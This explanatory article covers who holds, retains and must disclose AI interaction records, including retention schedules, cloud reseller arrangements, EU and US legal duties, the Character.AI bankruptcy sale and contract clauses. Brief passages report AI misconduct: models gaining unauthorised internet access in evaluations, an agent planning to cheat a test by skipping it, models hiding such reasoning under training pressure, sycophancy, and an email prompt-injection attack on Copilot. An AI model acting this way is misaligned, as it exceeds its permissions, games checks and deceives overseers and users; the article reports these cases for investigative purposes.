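# Legal custody and compelled disclosure of AI interaction records held by model providers

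## What the records are and who holds them

When a person or program uses an AI model over the internet, the company that runs the model usually stores some trace of the exchange. An interaction record is any such trace, including the question and answer, the account behind the request, the warning that an automatic safety check raised, and the log of what an AI agent did in other software. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, database or payment service. Lawyers, police and regulators want these records for the same reason they want emails and phone logs. After an AI system has moved money, deleted files or given advice that somebody followed, they have to find out who has the record and who can make that holder hand it over.

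Several parties often hold records of an AI interaction. The obvious place to look is the provider, the company that runs the model and receives the prompts. The deployer, the organization that uses the provider's model in its own work or product, may also have a log, as may a cloud company between the two or the maker of a tool that the agent called.

A provider can also hold a record without knowing what is in it. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find four security evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One incident dated from January, and nobody discovered it until August. By then, a deployer that relied on a provider's default deletion schedule would often have had nothing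 left to search.

### What one agent session leaves behind

An agent run produces far more records than a chat does. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research, includes in an agent's trace the instructions, search queries and retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, memory operations, messages between agents, and the final response. The provider's systems add data about the account, the model and the safety checks.

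| Record | What it contains | What it can help prove |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the provider or deployer places before the conversation | What the operator told the model to do |
| User prompts | What the person or calling program typed or uploaded | What the user asked for, and knew, at the time |
| Outputs | The text, code or commands that the model returned | What the user or another program received |
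| Hidden reasoning | Intermediate text that the model writes before answering | Why the model took a step, with some doubt |
| Tool trace | The agent's actions in other software, with inputs and results | What the agent did, and what it had read beforehand |
| Memory | Information that the system stored for reuse in later sessions | Where a fact or instruction came from if the current session does not contain it |
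| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and how the deployer had configured it | Which system is responsible, and whether a tester can repeat the result |
| Account and connection data | Names, payment details, login times, network addresses | Whose account made the request, when and from where |
| Safety flags | Scores and warnings from automatic classifiers | What the provider's systems detected, and when |

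The final output rarely explains an incident by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that looks up each user's order history before giving advice. When the order system is overloaded and rejects a lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone reading only the answers would blame the model, but the tool trace would show the failed lookup. The paper also cites an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which security testers put malicious instructions in an email and extracted sensitive data without the user's knowledge. The user's prompts would look innocent, because the evidence is in the email that the agent read.

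For this reason, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, recommends collecting as much as possible of the agent's context, meaning all the input available to the model, over the whole run. It also recommends recording how much autonomy the agent had in practice. This matters for blame, since a user who approved each payment is in a different position from one who let the agent run unattended.

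The system prompt and the model version matter because a provider can change either one without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. A user's copy of the chat would not normally show either change, so the explanation has to come from the provider. Logs can also be vague about the model version. In the optional request log that Google offers its cloud customers, the version field for Google's own Gemini models often contains only the word "default".

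Hidden reasoning is the hardest record to get. Investigators value it. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests. The same research found that penalizing a model for such thoughts during training can lead it to hide the behaviour, so reasoning that looks innocent is weak evidence that the model behaved well. Customers do not receive the raw text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, the customer gets at most a summary written by a different model, and on most recent models must request even that. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer sends back in later turns and Anthropic's server decrypts. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar design. A deployer's log may therefore contain the complete reasoning in a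 form that only the provider can read.

Account data identify an account, which is not always the same as a person. When a deployer's server sends the request, the provider sees the deployer's account and the server's address. The customer's name is in the deployer's records, and the provider has it only if the deployer chose to pass it on. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues for activity logs partly because they let an investigator tie an agent's behaviour to a user's specific choices.

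### Who holds each record

With a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, one company holds nearly all the records. It writes the system prompt, runs the model and most of the tools, and stores the conversations, memories and account data. OpenAI tells its users they can delete all of this stored data when they choose. The user has only what the app displays or exports.

When a deployer uses a direct API, its software sends prompts straight to the provider, and the two can each hold a record of the interaction. The deployer usually writes the system prompt and always receives the outputs, so it can log both. OpenAI, as a provider, keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of its safety classifiers. It also keeps "application state", the data a feature has to save in order to work. Some deployers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider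 does not store prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. In those cases, the deployer's log may be the only one.

Who holds tool traces and memory depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* classes the command line, the text editor, the memory tool and computer use (in which the model operates a screen) as client-side tools. They run on the deployer's machines, where the screenshots, files and memories stay. Code execution runs in Anthropic's containers and leaves data with Anthropic. Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores the whole session transcript until the customer deletes it.

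Third parties hold other traces. OpenAI warns that data sent to an MCP server, an outside service that an agent connects to through a common standard, falls under that service's own retention policy. The publisher of a web page that the agent fetched may also have logged the request.

Resale through a cloud platform is the most confusing arrangement, because different companies can hold the records for the same model depending on which product the deployer bought. According to the companies' documentation in late 2026, the records were divided as follows.

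| Product | Who holds retained prompts and outputs | What the model's developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and OpenAI models through Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No prompts or outputs |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Same as with the direct API |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | The two companies' accounts conflict |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Same as with the direct API |
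| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Azure infrastructure | Flagged content for review; scores, identifiers and billing data |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft, with saved state in the customer's own Azure tenant | No prompts or outputs |

AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS holds any Bedrock content that is retained and does not share it with the model's developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* applies the same rule to flagged traffic. This arrangement is recent, because in June 2026 AWS still described a setting that let it share customers' data with developers, and certain models required that setting. The developer may therefore have received a copy of records from an incident that summer, so identifying who holds them requires the date of the incident as well as the product name.

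Google's and Anthropic's documents conflict on where records from Google's platform go. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that retained data stays in Google Cloud. One of these pages may be out of date. A deployer can check the sharing setting for its own project, but an outsider cannot, and would do well to send any request for records to both companies.

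An invoice that names Foundry, Microsoft's platform, is not enough to identify who holds the records. Even the record of a single request can be split. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, for models hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic stores retained prompts and outputs on Azure infrastructure, while safety scores, identifiers and usage and billing data go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models on Foundry, and OpenAI has no access to the prompts. Microsoft also acts as data processor (the term in European data protection law for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf) for models it offers as serverless deployments.

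A cloud customer can also keep its own log. Google's version records the time, a request number and the full request and response in a database table that the customer chooses. The customer can set it to record only a fraction of requests, and it omits any exchange larger than 10 megabytes, so a missing entry does not prove that no exchange took place.

If the deployer runs a model on its own machines, no outside provider holds the records, and whoever controls the machine can erase what may be the only copy. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed three popular programs for running models locally on clean Windows and Linux systems and examined what they left on disk and in memory. He recovered prompt histories in plain text and detailed logs of model use. Ollama and LM Studio store data in predictable folders under the user's profile, while llama.cpp has no standard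 location and leaves its traces wherever the user ran it. Murtuza assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk or shredded files. He did not study shared servers, so his results are of little use for predicting what can be recovered from a company that runs a model for hundreds of staff, where the record depends on the logging the company set up.

In practice, records of a single interaction can be split among several holders. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent runs on a Claude model hosted on Azure. The agent reads a supplier's email, checks stock in the retailer's database and orders ten times the intended quantity through the supplier's website. The retailer has the system prompt, the email, the database replies and whatever else its programmers chose to log. Azure servers hold any prompts and outputs that Anthropic retained, and Anthropic's own systems hold the safety scores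 and identifiers. Microsoft has billing data, and the supplier has a log of the order it received.

An investigator needs identifiers that match across logs to join these pieces. Each response from Foundry carries two request numbers, which Anthropic asks customers to quote so that support staff can find the request in both Anthropic's and Microsoft's systems. Matching the logs is harder if the deployer didn't save these numbers. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that when one agent continued another's work, investigators may have to combine the logs of both.

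### The legal terms

Whether any of these holders must hand anything over depends on a few distinctions, most of them from US law.

Custody means having the record on one's own systems. Control is broader, and includes a legal right to get the record from whoever has it. A party to a US civil lawsuit must produce relevant records in its "possession, custody or control", so a deployer with a contractual right to its transcripts cannot refuse merely because Anthropic stores them. A deployer that holds encrypted reasoning has the file, but it probably lacks control over the readable text unless its contract gives it a right to the decrypted version.

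Preservation means keeping a record from being deleted, and production means handing it over. Courts order the two separately, and a company may have to preserve records for months without ever having to produce them.

Content is what the user and the model wrote to each other. Non-content data describe the account and the connection. OpenAI's documentation similarly separates "customer content" from "system data" such as account details, usage statistics and billing. US law protects content more strongly than non-content data, notably through the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits when communications and storage services may disclose users' data. Safety flags are harder to classify, and a court does not have to accept a company's label for them. Anthropic counts classifier scores among operational data that contain no prompts or outputs, yet a score that marks a prompt as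 a likely request for weapons advice reveals a good deal about what the user wrote.

A subpoena is a demand for records that usually doesn't need a judge's prior approval. In a US civil case, a lawyer can issue one. A warrant is a judge's order to search or seize. In the United States, it requires probable cause, meaning facts that give good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which the sides exchange evidence, the parties must answer each other's requests for documents. Anyone who is neither suing nor being sued is a non-party, and generally has no duty to produce anything until served with a subpoena. The provider is often a non-party, for instance when a customer sues only the deployer. Suing the model's developer does not always get the plaintiff the prompts either. If the agent ran through Amazon Bedrock, the developer may never have received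 them, and the plaintiff would then have to seek them from AWS or the deployer.

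## How long the records are kept

Providers set their own deletion schedules, which vary more by product than by company. Chat app conversations are often kept until the user deletes them, while many prompts sent through an API are deleted after 30 days. Legal rules complicate these schedules, because some require companies to keep logs and others require them to delete personal data.

### The providers' schedules

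OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation for as long as the user leaves it in the account. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may therefore hold a chat for up to a month after the user loses access to it through the app, and its support staff cannot restore the chat during that time. Files can last longer, because deleting a chat does not delete a file that the user saved separately.

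Claude's consumer plans follow nearly the same rule, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Google instead deletes chats automatically after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The companies differ most on temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days and Google keeps them for 72 hours, so anyone who learns of a temporary Gemini chat a week later will normally be too late to obtain it from Google.

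In business accounts, the employer often decides how long records are kept. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* lets an administrator choose 3, 18 or 36 months, or turn history off. The Gemini panel inside Docs and Gmail has a separate history for each app, which administrators can keep indefinitely. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, chats in Claude's business products stay until someone deletes them. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organization review how its staff use Claude. The records available through it include a log of account activity, which is kept for six years, and transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions that ran on employees' own machines, which are kept for six years by default. An employee might reasonably assume those transcripts exist only on the laptop.

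Retention periods for API records are harder to predict because they can differ widely between deployers of the same model. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but how long it keeps saved state depends on which endpoint (the address for a particular kind of request) the deployer's software called. The Responses endpoint stores results for at least 30 days by default, and the Conversations endpoint stores them until the deployer deletes them.

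Anthropic's pages give different retention periods for its API. According to the business page as of June 2026, Anthropic deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days. According to the newer developer documentation, Anthropic does not retain them by default, except for its most capable models, listed in *Covered Models*, which require 30 days of retention. This may reflect a change of policy. Until Anthropic clarifies, someone who needs a record from an older Claude model should not count on Anthropic having it, and a deployer that has promised its customers deletion should not assume that it has happened.

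Google has separate schedules for its two developer services. According to its *Data logging and sharing*, Google keeps project logs from the Gemini API for 55 days by default, but a developer can copy them into a dataset with no set time limit. On Google Cloud, Google may log prompts to its own ordinary models if a classifier flags them as suspicious, and it keeps the logged prompts for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. One Google Cloud interface also saves conversations unless the developer's software turns this off, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

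The table gives the default retention periods, which a contract can change. Several of these policies changed during 2026, so the date of each source page matters as much as the retention period it lists.

| Provider | Product | Default retention of prompts and outputs | Date of page |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, saved chats | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Late 2026 |
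| OpenAI | ChatGPT business workspaces | Until deleted, or as the workspace policy provides | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI | API | Abuse logs up to 30 days; saved state varies by endpoint | Undated, after September 2026 |
| OpenAI | API with zero data retention | None on eligible endpoints, with exceptions | Undated, after September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | July 2026 |
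| Anthropic | Claude business products | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; incognito chats up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | API | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | API | None by default, except Covered Models | Undated, after 9 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Covered Models, all platforms | At least 30 days | Undated, after 9 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | API with zero data retention | None on eligible features, unless flagged | Undated, after 9 November 2026 |
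| Google | Gemini apps | 18 months | 26 October 2026 |
| Google | Gemini apps, temporary chats | 72 hours | 26 October 2026 |
| Google | Gemini app, work accounts | 18 months, unless the administrator changes it | Undated |
| Google | Gemini API project logs | 55 days | Undated |
| Google | Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts up to 90 days | Undated |
| Google | Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Undated |
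| Google | Google Cloud with zero data retention | None, if the customer meets Google's conditions | Undated |

### Records that outlast the schedule

Providers usually keep content longest when a safety system has flagged it. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years and the safety classifier's scores for up to seven. After two years, it may therefore be possible to prove that the system flagged a conversation but not to read it. OpenAI reserves the right to keep content longer for security or legal reasons but doesn't specify how long.

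When human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so a request that identifies the user only by name or email address could miss them.

Users can unintentionally cause a provider to keep a record longer by submitting feedback. When a Claude user clicks the thumbs-down button on an answer, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. When a Gemini user who has turned activity history off submits feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats, and it keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

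Training data and trained models are less useful as evidence because they do little to show what a particular person asked on a particular day. If a consumer allows it, Anthropic may keep chats in its training systems for up to five years, in a form that no longer identifies the user. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models Anthropic has already trained.

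Memories may be kept for a different length of time than the chats that use them. A temporary ChatGPT chat does not create memories, but it can use existing ones if the user has chosen personalization. A memory that shaped an answer can therefore remain in the account after the chat is deleted. With Anthropic's memory tool, the deployer decides how long to keep memories.

Stored agent state often has no expiry date. OpenAI keeps the state from its agents endpoint until the customer deletes it. Agents run code in temporary containers, however, and OpenAI deletes a container's contents when it expires. Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days and the results of batch jobs for 29. An investigator may therefore find a complete transcript of an agent editing a spreadsheet but not the spreadsheet itself. When state is kept until the customer deletes it, whoever controls the account can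 also delete evidence, and that may be the person under investigation.

### How zero data retention works

Zero data retention requires the provider's approval and must switch off two kinds of storage. At OpenAI, it keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse monitoring logs and turns off saved state on the main endpoints, even if the deployer's software requests storage. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, applies only to the logs, so saved state can remain.

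Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Encrypted working data that the model computed from a prompt can also stay on the machine for up to 24 hours, which is too short to help most investigators. After giving a customer written notice, OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention for certain models to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then keep and read the content its classifiers flag.

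A zero data retention arrangement rarely covers everything a deployer does. Anthropic applies it to ordinary requests to the model, but not to its developer console, uploaded files, batch jobs, code execution or hosted agents. Anthropic usually still accepts requests that use these features, and stores the data under each feature's normal retention rule. It may also keep flagged content for up to two years, even under the arrangement. A deployer that tells a court no records exist because it has zero data retention could therefore easily be wrong. The opposing lawyer can test this claim by asking which features the deployer's software used.

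On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were among the most capable models, even for organizations that had zero retention for other models. Anthropic argued that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Customers objected, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft had restricted its internal use of them.

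That article's headline is overstated. Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models, but it still applies the 30-day default to every Covered Model, including the two it added on 9 November.

Anthropic and OpenAI now propose to let customers keep the copy of their traffic used for monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyze a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer's staff. The customer can store that traffic in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works similarly, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

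Under the older form of zero retention, the deployer's log was often the only record, and some deployers kept no log. The new systems create a second copy, and a deployer that holds it in its own storage will struggle to deny that it has possession, custody or control. A litigant who sent a demand to the provider would get very little readable material.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rule, though it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or identify faces. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the article does not list specific fields to record, and it does not require the full text of every prompt for any system.

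Article 19 requires the system's provider, and Article 26(6) its deployer, to keep the automatically generated logs for a time suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs "under their control". A company that breaches either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two.

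In the Act, the "provider" of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A software firm that sells a hiring tool built on a GPT model is the provider of that tool, while OpenAI only supplies the model. The duty to keep logs would fall on the software firm and on the employer that uses the tool. If the only detailed log is at OpenAI, the firm could argue that it does not control the log. But the firm chose the storage settings and can often retrieve or delete the data. No court has had to decide this question because the articles do not apply yet.

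These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The duties will not apply to most systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. For now, a company that relies on a 30-day schedule does not breach these articles. Once they apply, it will need to keep its own log for at least five months longer than that.

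Some industries have stricter rules. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or themselves) to keep business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. FINRA, the body that oversees these firms, reminded them in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. If a broker has a chatbot draft a letter and sends it to a client, the firm must keep the letter. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the prompt and discarded drafts, but a cautious firm will. An AI provider's default retention schedule will rarely satisfy the three-year requirement.

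### Legal duties to delete

By contrast, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose of processing requires. It sets no fixed period, so a company has to justify the one it chooses. Under the right to erasure in Article 17, people can in certain cases demand that a company delete their data without undue delay. The company normally has a month to respond.

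A deployer that uses a provider's API usually decides why and how to process the data, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR. A customer's erasure request therefore goes to the deployer, which must make sure that the provider deletes its copy too, so one request can destroy both records of an incident.

Under Article 17(3), a company may refuse to erase data to the extent that it needs them to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. This exception covers the transcript of a disputed transaction, but it would not justify storing every customer's chats for ten years in case one customer sues. Article 18 lets a person who needs data for their own claim ask the company to keep them when it would otherwise delete them.

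A second exception covers data that EU or member-state law obliges the company to keep. Once the AI Act's six-month minimum applies, a deployer will be able to cite that minimum against an erasure request, but only for the logs that the Act requires. A deployer that stores complete conversations when a list of events would do has a weaker case. The exception does not cover retention required by American law, so a US broker-dealer with clients in France can't rely on Rule 17a-4 alone and needs another ground under the GDPR, such as the exception for legal claims. Courts can also order a provider to stop deleting records, as one did in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

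### When the provider fails or is sold

The reliability of a retention schedule depends on the company that sets it. Even a financially healthy provider can close a product. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026 and does not promise that customers can still download their videos. Bankruptcy complicates retention further, because stored conversations become an asset that creditors want to sell.

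Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company offered its models, its training datasets and its users' private conversations for sale or license. Those conversations included the chats of 2.1 million minors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

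Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to Character.AI's plan to sell chats from minors' accounts. They argued that the company had promised users it would never sell their data. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) quoted Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, who complained that the company was offering children's sensitive conversations to the highest bidder without meaningful safeguards. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the proposed $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, a company formed one day before its bid.

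Such a promise restricts the sale of personal data in a US bankruptcy. If a company's privacy policy bars it from passing personal data to outsiders, section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code permits a sale that breaks the policy only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court approves the terms. The Code defines personal data mainly through identifiers such as names, addresses and card numbers. This definition fits chat transcripts poorly, since people can reveal a great deal about themselves without typing any of these. Jones wanted the court to go further and halt the sale of the data and models until it knew how the company had built the models, arguing that the company may have had no right to collect some of the data.

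In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company reported a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

If the court approves the sale, requests for an adult's chats should go to the buyer once it closes. A parent suing over a chatbot's conversations with a child would have to request the records from the bankrupt company, which may soon have no staff or money to search its servers. Excluding the minors' data from the sale does not delete them, but it leaves them with a company that has little reason to keep paying for storage. Which company holds a user's chats also depends on the age in Character.AI's records. The account of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult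 may well move to the buyer, so a lawyer in such a case should write to both companies.

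## Securing access by contract before anything goes wrong

A deployer can obtain many records without going to court, through the export tools and information rights in its contract with the provider. It has to arrange these before an incident, because some tools record nothing until the deployer switches them on, and a deployer that urgently needs a record has little bargaining power. In court, contractual rights can also put the provider's records within the deployer's control.

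### What a customer can export

Chat products for large organizations have the fullest exports. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes log files that each cover a fixed period, become available within minutes and cannot change afterwards. The available records include conversations, uploaded files, memories and the configuration of customized chatbots. Elastic, whose software collects these logs for customers, also lists tool calls by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the runs, memory access and connector calls of workspace agents.

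Anthropic's Compliance API gives Claude Enterprise customers chats, files and tool calls with their results. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists the gaps in these records. Transcripts of agent sessions omit hidden reasoning, images, tool definitions and settings for MCP servers. For sessions on an employee's own machine, a placeholder replaces the system prompt. An investigator might therefore see that an agent called a tool named "refund" with an amount of $5,000, but not the tool description specifying when to use it.

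Exported files can also differ from what the employee uploaded. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, Claude's chat service stores some Word, PowerPoint and PDF files only as extracted text, which the export returns under the original file name. Anyone who needs to prove what a signed contract looked like will have to find the original elsewhere if the service kept only its text.

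A Google customer's administrators can use Vault, the company's tool for managing evidence, to search Gemini app conversations by user and date and export them as XML, a structured text format (Google, 2025).

Deployers that build on an API get much less. Anthropic's *Compliance API* excludes the prompts and answers of software that connects with an API key, and limits standalone developer accounts to the log of account activity. Cribl, another company that collects logs, reports that OpenAI's compliance platform similarly gives developer accounts only records of connected apps and their logins. OpenAI has a separate audit log for administrative events, such as the creation of an API key. A deployer could therefore learn who created the key that an agent used, but not what the agent read or wrote, unless the deployer's own software had saved the exchange or stored it with the provider.

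| Record | Claude Enterprise export | ChatGPT Enterprise export | Compliance interfaces for API accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uploaded files | Yes, some only as extracted text | Yes | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, with results | Yes, for Codex and connected apps | Connected apps only, at OpenAI |
| Memory | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Hidden reasoning | Not in session transcripts | Not listed | No |
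| Safety classifier scores | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Administrative events | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The date a customer enabled an export can matter as much as its contents. Anthropic's activity log starts when an organization first turns on the Compliance API, and Anthropic does not add earlier events. According to Anthropic's *Visibility*, the same condition applies to transcripts of sessions on employees' machines. If an organization later shortens its retention period, older session transcripts become unavailable immediately, and lengthening the period again does not restore those that have expired.

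Employees can also remove evidence. When a user deletes a Claude chat, the export still lists it with the time of deletion, which proves that the chat existed, but the messages come back empty. An administrator with the right key can permanently erase the chat, which also removes it from the list. The activity log records which key connected to the Compliance API and when, so a company that suspects an administrator of destroying evidence should check that log first.

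Anthropic has another export with a similar name that is far less useful. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes a download that covers the past 180 days and identifies chats by number, without their titles or content. The organization's primary owner has to request a separate data export to get the conversations.

As the companies describe them, none of these exports includes safety classifier scores. Some API customers can get a log as a partial substitute if Anthropic approves them. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that records each time an Anthropic employee views the customer's prompts or outputs, with the reason and the employee's department but not their name. The log also records when Anthropic keeps content beyond the normal period, for example for a safety investigation.

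That second kind of entry could be very useful to a deployer because it shows that a copy still exists after the ordinary one is gone. But it identifies the content only by message number, so the deployer must have saved those numbers in its own log. Entries can take two business days to appear. Automated checks do not count as views, so a classifier may have flagged a conversation even if no entries appear.

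### The clauses that decide later access

Standard contracts cover privacy in detail but barely cover evidence. Anthropic's main contract documents are its *Commercial Terms of Service* and its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which governs personal data. OpenAI (2025) has a similar addendum, in force since 1 January 2026, which supplements its services agreement. The table compares the usual position with requests a customer could reasonably make.

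| Clause | Standard position | What a customer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Retention period | The provider's published schedule and the customer's settings | A minimum period in the signed contract |
| Legal hold on request | No general duty to suspend deletion; self-service holds for the Gemini app | Suspension within one business day of written notice, covering abuse logs and safety scores |
| Time to produce | Prompt for self-service exports; no general deadline for other records | A deadline, such as ten business days, for records that only the provider's staff can retrieve |
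| Format | Mostly JSON (a structured text format) at Anthropic and OpenAI; XML at Google | Original files, timestamps, model versions and request numbers |
| Notice of third-party demands | Notice where the law allows it, with no fixed number of days | A copy of the demand and a set period in which to object |
| Audit rights | Reports on request; inspections usually once a year at the customer's expense | An extra inspection after an incident, and permission to use the results in court |
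| Help with authentication | No specific promise | A signed statement on how the system created and stored the record |
| Flow-down to other companies | Privacy duties for subcontractors, but not for outside tools | The same retention and hold duties for cloud hosts; separate contracts with tool vendors |
| Duties after termination | Deletion within about 30 days, with exceptions | Export access for 90 days and written confirmation of deletion |

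A large customer may be able to negotiate such changes. For example, Anthropic's terms for US government buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, limit a federal agency's duties under the data processing addendum to those in federal law. A small deployer will usually have to accept the standard text and rely on its own log.

A promise about retention belongs in the signed contract. Anthropic can change its commercial terms by posting a new version, which normally takes effect after 30 days. Any other amendment needs both sides' signatures, so a salesperson's email promising a year of storage may not be binding.

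The most serious omission is that the retention and termination clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI do not require them to stop deleting records when a customer requests a legal hold. Anthropic may keep data after termination if it needs the data to resolve a dispute with that customer, but this does not help a deployer whose own client is suing it.

A deployer could argue that a hold is an instruction, since Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to process personal data as the customer instructs. The argument is stronger against Anthropic, whose addendum refers broadly to the customer's "documented instructions". OpenAI's addendum defines instructions as the contract and whatever the customer enters through the service's tools, so a letter to OpenAI's lawyers may not count. A specific hold clause would avoid this argument. Customers no longer need such a clause for the Gemini app, because administrators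 can now use Vault to place litigation holds on particular users or a whole department (Google, 2026).

Notice of a third party's demand gives the deployer a chance to object before the provider discloses the deployer's prompts. Anthropic promises to notify the customer promptly, unless the law expressly prohibits it, and to cooperate fully with the customer's efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires only reasonable efforts to notify the customer beforehand. The addendum makes a firmer promise, but only for personal data and demands from law enforcement, so a civil subpoena would fall under the agreement's weaker promise.

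Audit rights let a customer check the provider's controls, but they do not entitle it to search for a particular transcript. Anthropic also allows customers to use audit results only to meet regulatory audit requirements and to confirm that Anthropic complies with the addendum. A deployer that wanted to use the results to show a court how Anthropic stores its logs would need broader permission.

The customer must also do most of the work to show that an export is complete. Anthropic's lists don't include a total count or a checksum (a short code that changes if the data change). Anthropic advises customers to save the query, the time and a checksum for each record. This helps show that nobody altered the file after the export, but the customer would still need a statement from the provider to explain what happened before it.

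Flow-down clauses extend a provider's duties to the companies it relies on. Anthropic and OpenAI require their subprocessors, the outside companies that handle personal data for them, to accept similar privacy duties, and both providers remain liable for what those companies do. The duties do not extend to tools the customer chooses to connect. Anthropic's terms exclude third-party features, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) disclaim responsibility for data once it reaches an outside app. The customer has to agree on retention terms with the app's maker, and a deployer on Amazon Bedrock has to do so with AWS.

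Records are especially at risk when a contract ends. A former Anthropic customer has 30 days to request a copy of its data. Under OpenAI's services agreement, OpenAI will delete all customer content within 30 days, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it or the parties have agreed otherwise in writing. The addendum lets the customer request the return of personal data only. Both companies may keep content connected with abuse. As written, Google's duties last longer, because its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* remains in force until Google has deleted all the customer's data.

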